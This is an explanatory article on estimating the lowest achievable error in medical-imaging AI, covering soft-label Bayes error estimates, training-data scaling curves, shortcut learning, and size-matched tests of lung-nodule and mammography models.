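Ishida and colleagues estimate the lowest achievable error rate without using the images. That rate is the probability of the less likely class, averaged over all cases, so if someone supplied the true probability for each case, estimating it would take only arithmetic.

| Nodule | Probability malignant | Probability benign | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
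| A | 2% | 98% | 2% |
| B | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| C | 30% | 70% | 30% |
| D | 55% | 45% | 45% |
| E | 95% | 5% | 5% |

The last column averages 18.4%, which is the estimated floor. Nodule D alone contributes almost half of it. The number of pixels doesn't matter, because the method doesn't use them. With 1,000 cases, the estimate has at least a 95% chance of being within about 2.1 points of the truth, and with 10,000 cases within 0.7.

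The probabilities are hard to get. A biopsy shows whether a nodule was malignant, but not how likely that was. The diagnosis can't be used in place of the probability, because every case would then have a 0% or 100% chance of being malignant. The smaller of the two probabilities, benign or malignant, would always be zero, so the method would report a floor of zero for any disease.

One substitute is to ask several people to label each case and use the share of votes as the probability. Even if each vote were an independent draw from the true probability, this would underestimate the unavoidable error on average. For a nodule with a 50% probability of cancer, the unavoidable error is 50%. Three voters would all agree a quarter of the time, and the estimate would then be zero. Otherwise they would split two to one, and the estimate would be one third. The average estimate would be 25%, half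 the true figure. With fifty voters, it would be about 44%.

The size of this bias depends on the task. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) prove in *Practical Estimation of the Optimal Classification Error with Soft Labels and Calibration* that, as voters are added, the bias shrinks quickly for clear cases and slowly for ambiguous ones. For a collection of 10,000 small photographs with about 50 votes each, they show that the bias is at most 0.28 percentage points, whereas the earlier proof allowed for up to 56. But nearly all those photographs are easy. In a collection of indeterminate nodules, many cases would be near 50%, where extra voters reduce the bias least.

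### When a program beat the estimated floor

Real votes are not draws from the true probability, so floors estimated from them can be badly wrong. Ishida and colleagues used votes on the same photographs to estimate floors for four two-way sorting tasks, such as animals against man-made objects. In all four, a neural network called a Vision Transformer made fewer errors than the estimated floor, which should be impossible.

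Ishida and colleagues first suspected that the network had in effect memorised the test. They replaced the test pictures that duplicated training pictures, and then tried a newly collected set. The network did worse, especially on the new set, but its error was still below the estimated floor. A difference in how the pictures were labelled explained the result better. The collection's creators had found the photographs by searching for words such as "cat" and then shrunk them to 32 by 32 pixels. The voters saw only the shrunken versions and were often unsure. When Ishida and colleagues scored the network against randomly drawn votes instead of the original labels, its error rose to the estimated floor or slightly above.

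So the method had measured how hard it is to predict what a person will say about a blurry picture. The network also saw only the blurry pictures, yet it recovered the original labels more often than the votes implied was possible. Some of its success may reflect the choice of test pictures, but the pictures most likely contained information that the voters could not use with confidence. A panel of radiologists voting on nodules would create the same problem. A screening programme needs to know the minimum error rate for predicting cancer, but the votes would give the minimum for predicting radiologists' opinions.

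### Repairing the probabilities

In a 2025 paper, Ushio and colleagues propose a way to correct distorted probabilities. The method requires a score, which can be distorted, and one true outcome for each case. It sorts the cases by score and finds the sequence of probabilities closest to the outcomes that never decreases. Suppose five nodules, in order of rising score, turned out benign, malignant, benign, malignant and malignant. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the method gives both a 50% probability of malignancy. The fitted sequence is 0%, 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%, which gives an estimated floor of 20%. A real estimate would need thousands of cases.

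Ushio and colleagues tested the repair on 10,000 simulated points, two photograph collections, three collections of sentence pairs and 32,829 decisions by a machine-learning conference to accept or reject a paper. On the simulated points and the photographs, the unrepaired scores greatly overestimated the lowest possible error rate, and the repaired scores gave far more plausible estimates. One version of the repair, which sorts the scores into 25 bins, failed on pictures of clothing, where it put the lowest possible error rate well above the rate an ordinary network had already achieved.

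Nobody knows the true floor for real data, so the estimators were also checked indirectly. Replacing 20% of the labels with coin flips must raise a floor of 10% to 18%, and a good estimator should detect the rise. The never-decreasing fit was among the best methods on most of the collections. This check can reveal a bad estimator, but it can't confirm that the original floor was 10%.

Ushio and colleagues prove that the repair converges on the true floor if the scores rank all the cases correctly by their probability of being positive, but that is a demanding condition. Calibrated scores, where 30% of the cases scored 30% turn out positive, aren't enough. If half of all cases are malignant and the images separate the classes perfectly, a score of 50% for every case is perfectly calibrated but yields an estimated floor of 50%, when the true floor is zero.

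For medical imaging, this condition is nearly circular. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a score that ranks every case by its true probability of cancer gives the best possible trade-off between missed cancers and false alarms. A developer who had such a score could find the floor by measuring the score's performance, and would not need to estimate it. With an ordinary score, the method estimates the floor for that score, not for all the information in the scan.

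In September 2026, Ushio and colleagues extended the approach to the highest achievable AUC, which they calculated by comparing findings in pairs. If two nodules have an 80% and a 30% probability of cancer, the chance that only the first is malignant is 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%, and the chance that only the second is malignant is 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. The best program ranks the first higher, which is wrong when only the second is malignant. The highest achievable AUC is the sum of the larger figure from each pair, divided by the sum of both figures from every pair.

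They tried this on 10,000 simulated points for which the best AUC was 0.977. When the scores were distorted but still correctly ordered, the repaired estimates came close to that value. They then scrambled the order by increasing amounts, using 30 new datasets for each amount. The estimates stayed accurate with up to 2.44% of pairs in the wrong order, but were clearly inaccurate at 4.85% and got worse as that percentage rose.

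The method allows a radiologist to put at most 2.44% of pairs in the wrong order, which is a small tolerance for human readers. Two radiologists who both met that limit could disagree about the order of at most 4.88% of pairs. If they disagree on more, at least one isn't accurate enough for the method, and it would be hard to know which one to use.

Neither these tests of the direct method nor the simulations by Wheat and colleagues used medical images. Ishida and Ushio mention diagnosis as a natural use, because hospitals could share doctors' confidence ratings without sharing scans, but they don't report the lowest achievable error rate for lung nodules or mammograms. Any claim that a particular share of false positives is irreducible therefore needs other evidence.

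### Why expert performance is a poor substitute

People often estimate irreducible overlap by treating expert readers as the limit, which can make the estimate too high or too low. They argue that if experienced radiologists disagree about a nodule, the scan must be ambiguous.

Experts can agree about an ambiguous picture. In the earlier three-picture example, 60% of the round, spiculated nodules were malignant. Every competent reader would call them suspicious, so the panel would show no disagreement, yet the unavoidable error for these nodules is 40%. Experts can also agree because they all miss the same visible difference, which their shared training never taught them to look for.

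Experts can also disagree for reasons unrelated to the image. Suppose two radiologists both think a woman's finding has a 3% chance of being cancer. One recalls women when the chance is at least 2% and the other when it is at least 5%, so only the first recalls her. Treating their votes as probabilities would give a 50% chance of cancer, instead of the 3% they both estimated, and an unavoidable error of 50%.

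Researchers can see such differences when many readers look at the same films. *Reconciling Binary Replicates* (2025) uses a set of 64 positive and 84 negative mammograms, which nearly all the radiologists on a panel read in full, so researchers can estimate each radiologist's false-positive rate and miss rate. Because the radiologists read practically the same images, differences between their rates that are too large to be due to chance must come from the readers.

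Experts' error rate is somewhat more useful than their disagreement, because no classifier, human or software, can have an error rate below the floor for the information it has. But radiologists often have earlier scans and a medical history that the program never receives, and then their error rate is a poor guide to the floor for a single image. Pathologists also sometimes disagree on the tissue diagnosis, which adds errors that have nothing to do with the scan.

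### Information that readers do not see

Several programs have extracted information from medical images that specialists didn't know was there. Poplin and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. When tested on other patients, the networks distinguished men from women with an AUC of 0.97. Eye doctors had not thought that these photographs showed a person's sex.

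In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from their images. On external datasets, the AUC was 0.91 to 0.99 for X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 for chest CT and 0.81 for mammograms. The team tested simple explanations, but body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and breast density with 0.61.

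These results show that an image can contain information experts can't see, but not that this includes the missing information about cancer. A retinal photograph can reveal a person's sex almost perfectly while a CT scan of an 8 mm nodule reveals very little about its cells.

Programs that predict future cancer are more relevant. Sybil estimates the risk of lung cancer over the next six years from one low-dose CT scan, without a radiologist's notes or the patient's smoking history. Mikhael, Wohlwend and colleagues (2023), who developed it, reported AUCs for cancer within one year of 0.92 on 6,282 scans from the NLST, 0.86 on 8,821 from Massachusetts General Hospital and 0.94 on 12,280 from Chang Gung Memorial Hospital in Taiwan.

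The one-year figures include cancers that were already visible on the scan, so they partly measure ordinary detection. Over the full six years, the chance that Sybil gave the higher risk score to whichever of two people developed cancer sooner was 0.75, 0.81 and 0.80 in the three collections. Ranking later cancers is harder, but these results are still far better than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

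Mirai uses mammograms to predict a woman's risk of breast cancer over five years. *Multi-Institutional Validation of a Mammography-Based Breast Cancer Risk Model* (Yala, Mikhael and colleagues, 2022) tested it on 128,793 mammograms from 62,185 women at seven hospital systems in five countries. Its concordance index ranged from 0.75 to 0.84.

A program could predict a cancer that readers haven't reported in two ways. It may detect a very small tumour that they overlooked, in which case better detection could also help to clear harmless findings. Or it may recognise a person at high risk, for example from dense breasts or smoke-damaged lungs, which is useful for deciding how often to screen them but less useful for judging whether a particular spot is malignant. In either case, much overlap remains. If the scores followed two normal curves, a program with an AUC of 0.80 would have to flag about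 68% of the people who stay healthy to catch 95% of the cancers.

A further objection is that some of this hidden information may be a shortcut, a feature that goes with the disease in one collection of scans but has no lasting connection to it. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a clear case. Pneumonia was far more common in X-rays from one hospital system than in those from another, and networks could identify almost perfectly which system an X-ray came from. Predicting pneumonia from the hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on both collections reached 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third.

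If a hospital's mark on an image is correlated with the diagnosis, a model can use the mark as a shortcut. This lowers the irreducible overlap in the collection where the correlation holds, but not at hospitals where it is absent. Sybil and Mirai kept much of their accuracy in several countries, so the quirks of one hospital can't explain most of that accuracy. But testing in more places can't exclude a shortcut that all the hospitals share, such as signs on the scan that doctors were already watching a patient more closely.

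## Experiments that vary the amount of training data

Researchers can also look for the floor by measuring the learning curves of real programs. The largest experiments test how well programs find disease among mostly normal images. A few smaller experiments include benign lesions that could be mistaken for cancer, and these are more relevant to false alarms.

### From 30,000 to 3.5 million chest X-rays

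*Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (Ilse, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, which used chest X-rays from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. The researchers, from Microsoft and the Mayo Clinic, started with two published programs. MedImageInsight learns by matching X-rays to the reports radiologists wrote about them, and RAD-DINO learns from the images alone. This general training, called pretraining, teaches a program to turn an image into a list of useful features before it learns to make a particular diagnosis.

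Ilse and colleagues continued the pretraining with 30,000, 50,000, 100,000, 1 million or 3.5 million X-rays. Each set contained all the images in the smaller ones. The team then froze each program and trained a small classifier on its features for 20 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether the X-ray showed a rib fracture. This last step always used the same set of about 1.5 million labelled images. The experiment therefore measures how much extra pretraining helps a classifier that already has plenty of labelled cases, not the effect of adding labelled cases.

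The team scored each task by average precision, which is roughly the positive predictive value averaged over all levels of sensitivity. For x pretraining images, the fitted curves were:

MedImageInsight: average precision = 0.447 × x^0.012

RAD-DINO: average precision = 0.466 × x^0.004

With exponents this small, ten times as many X-rays multiply MedImageInsight's score by 10^0.012, or 1.028, which adds about 1.4 percentage points to a score of 50%. For RAD-DINO, the gain is about half a point. MedImageInsight's measured score rose from 50.3% before the extra pretraining to 52.8% after 3.5 million images, and RAD-DINO's rose from 49.6% to 50.4%. Some of this may be due to longer training, because the team trained for 20 minutes on the smallest set and about 41 hours on the largest.

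The average hides larger gains on some of the less common findings. These are MedImageInsight's scores:

| Finding | Share of X-rays | Before | After 3.5 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) | 10.4% | 84.4% | 85.4% |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 2.6% | 76.8% | 81.6% |
| Rib fracture | 2.3% | 45.1% | 51.8% |
| Hernia | 0.8% | 65.1% | 68.6% |
| Thickened airway walls | 0.6% | 10.3% | 12.6% |

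Thickened airway walls still scored very low after training on 3.5 million images. Rarity alone can't explain this, since hernias are almost as rare and scored 68.6%. Ilse and colleagues attribute the low-scoring findings to noisy labels, because radiologists disagree, some of the original reports are wrong, and the language model that turned reports into labels made mistakes. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and a finding that barely shows on an X-ray would also score low.

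The fitted curves can't show whether some error would remain however much data was added, because a pure power law has no term for irreducible error. If MedImageInsight followed its formula indefinitely, its score would reach 100% after about 10²⁹ X-rays and then keep rising, which is impossible. *Compute-Optimal Network Design for Echocardiography Myocardial Segmentation and Perfusion Quantification* (2026) notes that some researchers add a term for irreducible error. Ilse and colleagues didn't, but they warn that power laws often hold only over a narrow range.

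### Predicting a curve from its first 50 cases

Nechaev, Przhezdzetskaia and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Samples to Label for an Application Given a Foundation Model?*, did include a limit. They trained classifiers for 21 conditions visible on chest X-rays, using between 5 and 1,000 positive cases and five normal cases for each positive one. They repeated each run ten times and fitted this curve to the results:

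AUC(n) = α − β / n^γ

Here n is the number of positive cases, α is the AUC that the program would approach with unlimited data, β sets how far below α it starts, and γ sets how quickly that gap shrinks as n grows. In an invented example with α = 0.95, β = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, the shortfall with 25 cases is 0.5/√25 = 0.10, so the AUC is 0.85. It rises to 0.90 with 100 cases, 0.925 with 400 and 0.945 with 10,000, but never passes 0.95.

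A hospital can't always label 50 cases and work out how many more it needs, because the first few points don't fix the whole curve. Nechaev and colleagues found that the prediction error fell quickly until they had about 50 to 100 positive cases, but some early predictions were badly wrong. For collapsed areas of lung, one program's curve after 67 cases implied an AUC of 0.90, but the program reached only 0.81 with all the cases available.

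The fitted value of α is also a poor guide to irreducible overlap. The team allowed it to lie only between 0.8 and 1.0, so the fit could not have produced a limit below 0.8. The negative cases were also normal, and a program that can tell a lung mass from a healthy lung may still be unable to tell a cancer from a granuloma.

Changing the program often mattered more than adding labels. The team compared four networks on the same images of lung masses:

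| Program | AUC with all training cases | Predicted positive cases needed for an AUC of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.71 | more than 1 million |
| Rad-DINO | 0.81 | 156,000 |
| XrayCLIP | 0.86 | 7,605 |
| XraySigLIP | 0.96 | 53 |

XraySigLIP extracted much more information than ResNet-50 from the same X-rays. A developer who had tried only ResNet-50 might have concluded that the X-rays contained little more information. Design alone doesn't explain the difference, because ResNet-50 had learned from everyday photographs, whereas XraySigLIP had learned from about a million medical images paired with text.

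*Comparative Evaluation of Radiomics and Deep Learning Models for Disease Detection* found a similar difference between types of program. A random forest, which averages many simple decision rules, improved from an AUC of 0.741 with 24 chest X-rays to 0.886 with 2,000. A neural network called InceptionV3 started at 0.844 and reached 0.996 with 4,000.

### Curves for benign and malignant findings

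In *From 2D to 3D Without Extra Baggage*, Truong Vu, Guo and colleagues (2025) provide a curve that is more relevant to false alarms. They studied breast tomosynthesis, which takes X-rays from several angles and reconstructs the breast as a stack of slices. Their training set included 2,311 breasts with cancer, 8,524 with benign findings and 10,266 with neither. In the test set, which came from different clinics, more than half of the cancer-free breasts had a benign finding.

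| Share of training data | Breasts with cancer | Cancers found at one false mark per four scans | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 230 | 61% | 0.91 |
| 40% | about 920 | 71% | 0.94 |
| 100% | 2,311 | 77% | 0.95 |

The AUC seems to be levelling off, but these three figures are compatible with very different limits. If s is the share of the data used, both of these formulas reproduce all three AUCs to two decimal places:

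AUC = 1 − 0.05 / s^0.25

AUC = 0.96 − 0.01 / s^0.7

With ten times the full training set, the first formula predicts an AUC of 0.97 and the second predicts 0.96. With unlimited data, the first predicts perfect separation, while the second would leave a false-positive rate of about 20% at 95% sensitivity if scores followed two bell curves. Three rounded measurements are not enough to choose between these formulas. The share of cancers found was also still rising by several percentage points at the last increase in training data.

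Another comparison by Truong Vu and colleagues is harder to explain by a shortage of cases. An earlier version of their program, which reads ordinary flat mammograms, found 61% of cancers at one false mark per four images before any training on the new collection. After further training on flat mammograms from the collection, it found 62%, and its AUC stayed at 0.89. The tomosynthesis version, trained on images of the same women and scored by the same rule, found 80% and had an AUC of 0.95. Tomosynthesis slices separate tissues that overlap in a flat mammogram, so they give the program information that extra flat images would not.

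Two experiments from 2026 vary the training size for lesions in other organs. In *Multi-Granularity 3D Kidney Lesion Characterization from CT Volumes*, Liang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a program to find and describe kidney cysts, which are usually harmless, and solid kidney lesions, which may be cancer. They used between 5% and 100% of their examinations. Performance on cysts was still rising with the full set, while performance on solid lesions stayed flat and close to zero. Liang and colleagues attribute the flat curve to the scarcity of solid lesions, and the small counts support this explanation. They had 101 solid lesions for training and only 13 for testing, so finding one more or one fewer in the test set would change the share found by nearly eight percentage points.

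*Diagnosis by Composition* (2026) reports how the amount of training data affected a program that outlines liver lesions, including cancers that began in the liver and cancers that spread there. The average Dice score, which measures how well the program's outline matches the true one, rose from 0.070 with 10% of the training data to 0.275 with 80% and 0.312 with all of it, where 1 is a perfect match. This program plainly needed more data or a better design, but outlining a lesion is a different task from deciding whether it is benign.

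### Mammography, from 100,000 examinations to 768,000

The DREAM challenge, an open competition held in 2016 and 2017, was an early test of AI trained on a large collection of mammograms. *Evaluation of Combined Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Assessment to Interpret Screening Mammograms* (Schaffter, Buist and colleagues, 2020) describes the results. The main collection had 144,231 screening examinations, of which 100,974 were for training, but only 669 of the women in the training set had cancer. The labels recorded whether a breast had cancer, but not where.

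The best program had an AUC of 0.855. At the radiologists' sensitivity of 85.9%, its specificity was 68.5%, so it flagged almost a third of the examinations without cancer. No single program outperformed the American radiologists. Teams could also train on other data, so the score doesn't measure the value of these 100,974 examinations alone.

It was also possible to get a higher score from the images without enlarging the organisers' training collection. After the competition, eight leading teams refined their programs and the organisers combined them. The combination reached an AUC of 0.895 on the test examinations, compared with 0.858 for the best single entry, which had also used earlier mammograms and clinical details.

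Park, Witowski and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Modal AI System for Screening Mammography*, had far more cancers to work with. They trained one version of their system on 496,832 examinations from New York University's hospitals and a second on 768,493. The number of breasts with cancer rose from 8,193 to 13,136. They then tested both versions on collections from elsewhere:

| Test collection | Examinations | AUC, first version | AUC, second version |
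|---|---|---|---|
| OPTIMAM (Britain) | 11,633 | 0.929 | 0.942 |
| CSAW-CC (Sweden) | 23,395 | 0.982 | 0.988 |
| EMBED (United States) | 9,998 | 0.890 | 0.922 |
| BCS-DBT (United States, tomosynthesis) | 5,610 | 0.944 | 0.976 |
| CMMD (China) | 1,774 | 0.891 | 0.892 |
| CBIS-DDSM (United States, scanned film) | 188 | 0.827 | 0.791 |

The first four gains are statistically significant. Small changes in AUC near the top of the scale can also matter a great deal. If the scores for positive and negative cases in the tomosynthesis collection each followed a bell curve, the rise from 0.944 to 0.976 would cut the false-positive rate at 95% sensitivity from about 27% to 12%.

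It isn't clear how much of this came from the extra examinations, because other things changed at the same time. The number of examinations rose by 55%, but the number of standard mammograms on which radiologists had drawn boxes around cancers rose almost sevenfold, from 3,795 to 26,043. The team also refined the system's design.

The second version did no better than the first on CMMD or CBIS-DDSM. Both collections consist of women with biopsied lesions and contain no normal screening examinations, so benign lesions make up far more of their cancer-free cases than in a screening programme. We would expect this result if the extra training helped mostly with healthy tissue and did little for benign lesions that look like cancer. The evidence is weak, though, because CBIS-DDSM has only 188 test examinations, all on scanned film, and the Chinese images in CMMD may differ from the New York ones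 in other ways.

### When outside cases made a program worse

Cancers are rare in screening, so developers often want to add cancer cases from other collections. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) tested this with the Canadian screening collection described by Kendall and colleagues. They froze a network that other researchers had pretrained on mammograms and trained only a final layer to separate suspicious examinations from normal ones. They then added biopsied cases from CMMD, CBIS-DDSM or both to the training data, and tested every version on the same Canadian mammograms.

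| Training data | AUC on Canadian screening mammograms |
|---|---|
| Canadian only | 0.737 |
| Canadian + CMMD | 0.644 |
| Canadian + CBIS-DDSM | 0.640 |
| Canadian + both | 0.620 |

The extra cases made the program miss more suspicious findings. At a fixed threshold, sensitivity dropped from 66% to between 53% and 55%. Specificity hardly changed, so healthy women had about as many false alarms as before.

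Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues suspect shortcut learning, as in the pneumonia network that relied on hospital differences. All the normal training images were Canadian and all the added images were abnormal, so the program could reduce its training errors by learning to recognise foreign scanners and old film. That would not help on a test containing only Canadian images. Although every image had been prepared in the same way, clues to its source remained: when the team trained the final layer to identify which collection an image came from, it reached an AUC of 0.9998.

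One of their results fits this explanation poorly. They also tested the programs on mixed sets in which some of the suspicious cases came from the outside collections. A program that relied on the shortcut should have spotted those cases easily and scored very well, but the AUCs were only about 0.65. Another possibility is that the outside cancers were too obvious, and training on large, clear tumours may have made the program worse at detecting the faint signs that matter in screening. The drop in performance is well established for this one frozen network, but its cause remains unclear. A network that could adjust all its layers might perform better.

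Ilse and colleagues saw a related effect without adding any foreign cases. They tested their chest X-ray programs on VinDr, a public collection from outside the Mayo Clinic. Pretraining on 3.5 million Mayo images raised MedImageInsight's average precision on VinDr from 52.0% to 58.9%, but lowered RAD-DINO's from 60.2% to 57.7%. They think RAD-DINO's original training images resembled VinDr more closely, and the Mayo pretraining erased some of what it had learned from them.

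More varied training data can also help. *Report Supervision* (2026) describes a method for training tumour detectors on CT scans that have a written report but no drawn outline, which makes it much easier to combine scans from many hospitals. Adding more than 6,000 report-only scans to 200 outlined ones improved detection, as did adding more than 40,000 to over 6,000 outlined ones. Detection also improved at hospitals that had supplied no training data.

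### Better labels and better starting points

Unlike Park and colleagues, Truong Vu and colleagues varied the labels and the images separately. Removing images reduced their program's detection of cancers much more than removing labels did. In the full training set, about 40% of the breasts with cancer had a box drawn around the tumour. When they kept all the images but used boxes for only 2%, or about 50 breasts, the share of cancers found at one false mark per four scans fell from 77% to 74%. When they discarded 90% of the images instead, it fell to 61%.

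The program's design mattered most when training cases were scarce. Four designs found between 41% and 61% of cancers when trained on 10% of the data, and between 69% and 77% when trained on all of it. Pretraining on mammograms instead of everyday photographs also helped most at 10%, adding 11 percentage points.

In other tasks, better labels have made up for having far fewer cases. *Quality versus quantity of training datasets for artificial intelligence–based whole liver segmentation* compared carefully checked outlines of the liver with outlines of mixed quality. A program trained on 244 scans with carefully checked outlines did as well as programs trained on 1,420 or more scans with mixed-quality outlines. With the mixed-quality outlines, performance barely improved beyond 710 scans, with a Dice score of about 0.97. However, the liver is a large organ with a fairly clear edge, and outlining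 it is much easier than judging a small nodule.

*Constructing Ophthalmic MLLM for Positioning-diagnosis Collaboration Through Clinical Cognitive Chain Reasoning* (2025) found an even sharper contrast in a program that answers questions about photographs of the eye. Adding more training data built from plain disease labels produced no significant improvement. With richer annotations, accuracy rose steadily as data was added, and 10% of the richer data worked about as well as all of the plainer data. A developer who had seen only the results with plain labels could easily have concluded that the photographs were limiting accuracy, when the labels were.

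### Which false alarms more cases can cure

A model's average error can also stop falling while its performance on rare cases is still improving. *General versus site specific quantile random forest models* describes software that predicts whether a radiotherapy treatment plan will pass a quality check. The software's average error levelled off after about 964 of roughly 15,000 plans. But fewer than 6% of plans fail, so the average depended almost entirely on those that pass. The remaining plans still supplied more failures for training and testing.

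Screening has the same problem. Suppose a harmless variant occurs in one healthy person in 1,000 and a program flags it every time. If the program learned to recognize the variant as harmless, its false-positive rate would fall by 0.1 percentage points, too little to notice on most learning curves. Yet 20 such variants would cause about 200 false alarms among 10,000 healthy people. More training cases should remove most of these alarms if the variants look different from cancer, though developers may have to seek out examples.

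More training data can also fix errors caused by unfamiliar equipment. A new scanner may produce sharper edges or more grain than the training images had, and the program may label the difference as disease. Ilse and colleagues found that 30,000 local X-rays were enough for MedImageInsight to outperform its published version on Mayo Clinic patients. They measured average precision across many findings, so the result doesn't show how many false alarms disappeared. It suggests, though, that adapting a program to one hospital can take far fewer images than building one from scratch.

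Breast implants are easy to recognise, and a program trained on enough images of them should learn to ignore their edges and folds, but many programs have been trained on too few. Park and colleagues excluded women with implants from their clinical study because they had not validated the system for these patients. *Image-Based Breast Implant Detection for Mammography Dataset Curation and Near-Real-Time Deployment* (2026) warns that a network pretrained on mammograms may also do poorly on ruptured implants and dense breasts if its training data contained few of them. More cases may end the confusion over implants, but dense tissue will still hide some tumours.

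More training examples can help a program distinguish some surgical scars in the breast from cancer. A scar can have the same spikes as a cancer, but metal clips or a dent in the skin may reveal the earlier operation, and the program can learn to use those clues. If a scar has no such clues and looks exactly like a tumour, the program would need other information, such as a record of the operation or an earlier mammogram.

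## Tests on harmless and malignant findings chosen to look alike

Most benign lung nodules in a screening collection are small, so a program can recognize them as benign almost entirely by size. A test on such a collection mainly shows how well the program handles these easy cases. To test it on harmless nodules that resemble cancer, researchers have it distinguish malignant nodules from benign ones of the same size, or from benign ones that looked suspicious enough for doctors to take a tissue sample.

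### How easy cases raise the score

The AUC compares every malignant nodule with every benign one, so it is an average over the kinds of benign nodule in the test:

AUC = (share of easy nodules × AUC against them) + (share of hard nodules × AUC against them)

Suppose 900 of 1,000 benign nodules are 4 mm specks, which a program always ranks below the cancers. The other 100 look like cancers, and in a test with only these as the benign cases, the program's AUC is 0.70. With all 1,000 included, its AUC is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.70, or 0.97. A large improvement on the look-alikes, from 0.70 to 0.80, would raise the overall AUC only from 0.97 to 0.98.

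In real data, much of the ability to tell malignant nodules from benign ones comes from size. *Malignancy risk estimation of pulmonary nodules in screening CTs* (van Riel, Ciompi and colleagues, 2017) compared 62 malignant nodules from a Danish screening trial with two sets of benign ones. The first set was 120 nodules drawn at random, with a median diameter of 5 mm, against 12 mm for the cancers. The second, size-matched set was 118 nodules chosen to be closer in size to the cancers. Eleven doctors and the PanCan model, also called the Brock model, each scored every nodule. The model is a formula that estimates the risk of cancer from a person's age, sex, family history and emphysema (lung damage, usually from smoking), and from the size, type, location, number and spiculation (spiky edges) of the nodules.

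| Basis of the ranking | AUC, random benign nodules | AUC, size-matched benign nodules |
|---|---|---|
| Nodule size alone | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Full PanCan formula | 0.93 | 0.71 |
| Eleven doctors (average) | 0.91 | 0.82 |

The formula's other eight inputs improved on size alone by less than two points. On randomly chosen nodules, the doctors showed no clear advantage over the formula in AUC. On matched nodules, the doctors were clearly better, probably because they also judged the edge and the surrounding lung. Spikes, distortion of nearby tissue and pulling on the lung's lining were all more common around the cancers.

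The benign nodules were only loosely matched to the cancers. Their median diameter was 9 mm, 3 mm less than that of the cancers, which explains why size alone scored 0.69 rather than the 0.50 expected from guessing. The set also contained some easy cases, because about 14% of the matched benign nodules were calcified and none of the cancers were.

### One neural network in three tests

A Dutch group at Radboud University Medical Center has tested one neural network repeatedly in this way. *Deep Learning for Malignancy Risk Estimation of Pulmonary Nodules* (2021) describes how they trained it on 16,077 nodules from the NLST, of which 1,249 were malignant. The network receives a 5 cm cube of the scan centred on the nodule. In its first test on outside data, using nodules from the same Danish trial, it had an AUC of 0.96 when the benign nodules were chosen at random and 0.86 when they were matched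 in size to the malignant ones. Four thoracic radiologists averaged 0.90 and 0.82 on the same nodules, though their lower scores could be due to chance.

Antonissen, Venkadesh and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test in *External Test of a Deep Learning Algorithm for Pulmonary Nodule Malignancy Risk*. They pooled the first scans from the Danish trial, an Italian trial and a Dutch-Belgian trial, which together had 7,614 benign and 180 malignant nodules. The algorithm's AUC was 0.94 on the full set and 0.79 on a subset containing all the cancers but only 360 benign nodules of matching size.

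The third test used incidental nodules, which doctors find by chance on scans done for other reasons. Dinnessen, Peeters and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a screening-trained DL model for pulmonary nodule malignancy estimation*, collected solid and part-solid nodules of 5 to 15 mm from a Dutch hospital. They excluded plainly benign nodules, such as calcified ones, fatty hamartomas and those beside a fissure. The network had an AUC of 0.89 on the full set. For a harder comparison, they paired 47 solid cancers with 47 solid benign nodules. The median diameters were 11.4 and 11.2 mm, a much closer match than in the Danish set. The AUC fell to 0.78 on this subset.

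### From AUC to false alarms

A drop from 0.94 to 0.79 may sound moderate, but it is large when expressed as false alarms. The conversion needs an assumption, and the simplest is the one used earlier: the scores of benign and malignant nodules follow two bell curves of equal width. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is then:

separation = √2 × z(AUC)

Here z(AUC) is the point on a standard bell curve where the share of the area below it equals the AUC. For an AUC of 0.94, z is 1.555 and the separation is 2.20. The threshold that catches 95% of the cancers is 1.645 below the malignant centre, or 0.55 above the benign centre, and 29% of benign nodules score above it. For an AUC of 0.79, the separation is 1.14. The 95% threshold is then 0.50 below the benign centre, and 69% of benign nodules score above it.

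The table shows this conversion for all three tests. The formula's Danish figures come from van Riel and colleagues, who used almost the same nodules.

| Test | Network: AUC | Network: false positives at 95% sensitivity | Formula: AUC | Formula: false positives at 95% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish, random | 0.96 | 20% | 0.93 | 33% |
| Danish, size-matched | 0.86 | 55% | 0.71 | 81% |
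| European, all nodules | 0.94 | 29% | 0.93 | 33% |
| European, size-matched | 0.79 | 69% | 0.60 | 90% |
| Incidental, all nodules | 0.89 | 46% | 0.86 | 55% |
| Incidental, size-matched | 0.78 | 71% | 0.58 | 91% |

The network and the formula perform almost equally well on the full European set. On the matched set, only the formula falls close to chance, so the scans must contain useful information about cancer beyond nodule size. As further evidence, Dinnessen and colleagues found that the network's scores had a correlation of only 0.52 with nodule size, compared with 0.88 for the formula's, where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly. However, they left spiculation out of the formula because readers often disagree about it, and this omission may have hurt the formula's performance on matched nodules.

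The Radiological Society of North America's news report *Deep Learning Model Estimates Cancer Risk of Lung Nodules* gives examples from the European test. A 71-year-old man had an adenocarcinoma only 6.8 mm across. The formula estimated his cancer risk at 1.2%, and the network estimated it at 15.9%. A 50-year-old woman had a benign 19 mm nodule, and her estimated risk was 32.7% with the formula and 4.7% with the network.

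Even the network would flag about seven in ten of the size-matched benign nodules if it had to catch 95% of the cancers. The Danish figure of 55% is less trustworthy than the other two because the cancers in that set were larger than the benign nodules, so the network could still use size to tell them apart. The European test also includes the Danish trial, so the two are not independent. The sample of incidental nodules was small, so the 95% confidence interval for the AUC is wide, from 0.69 to 0.88, which corresponds to false-positive rates from 83% down to 49%.

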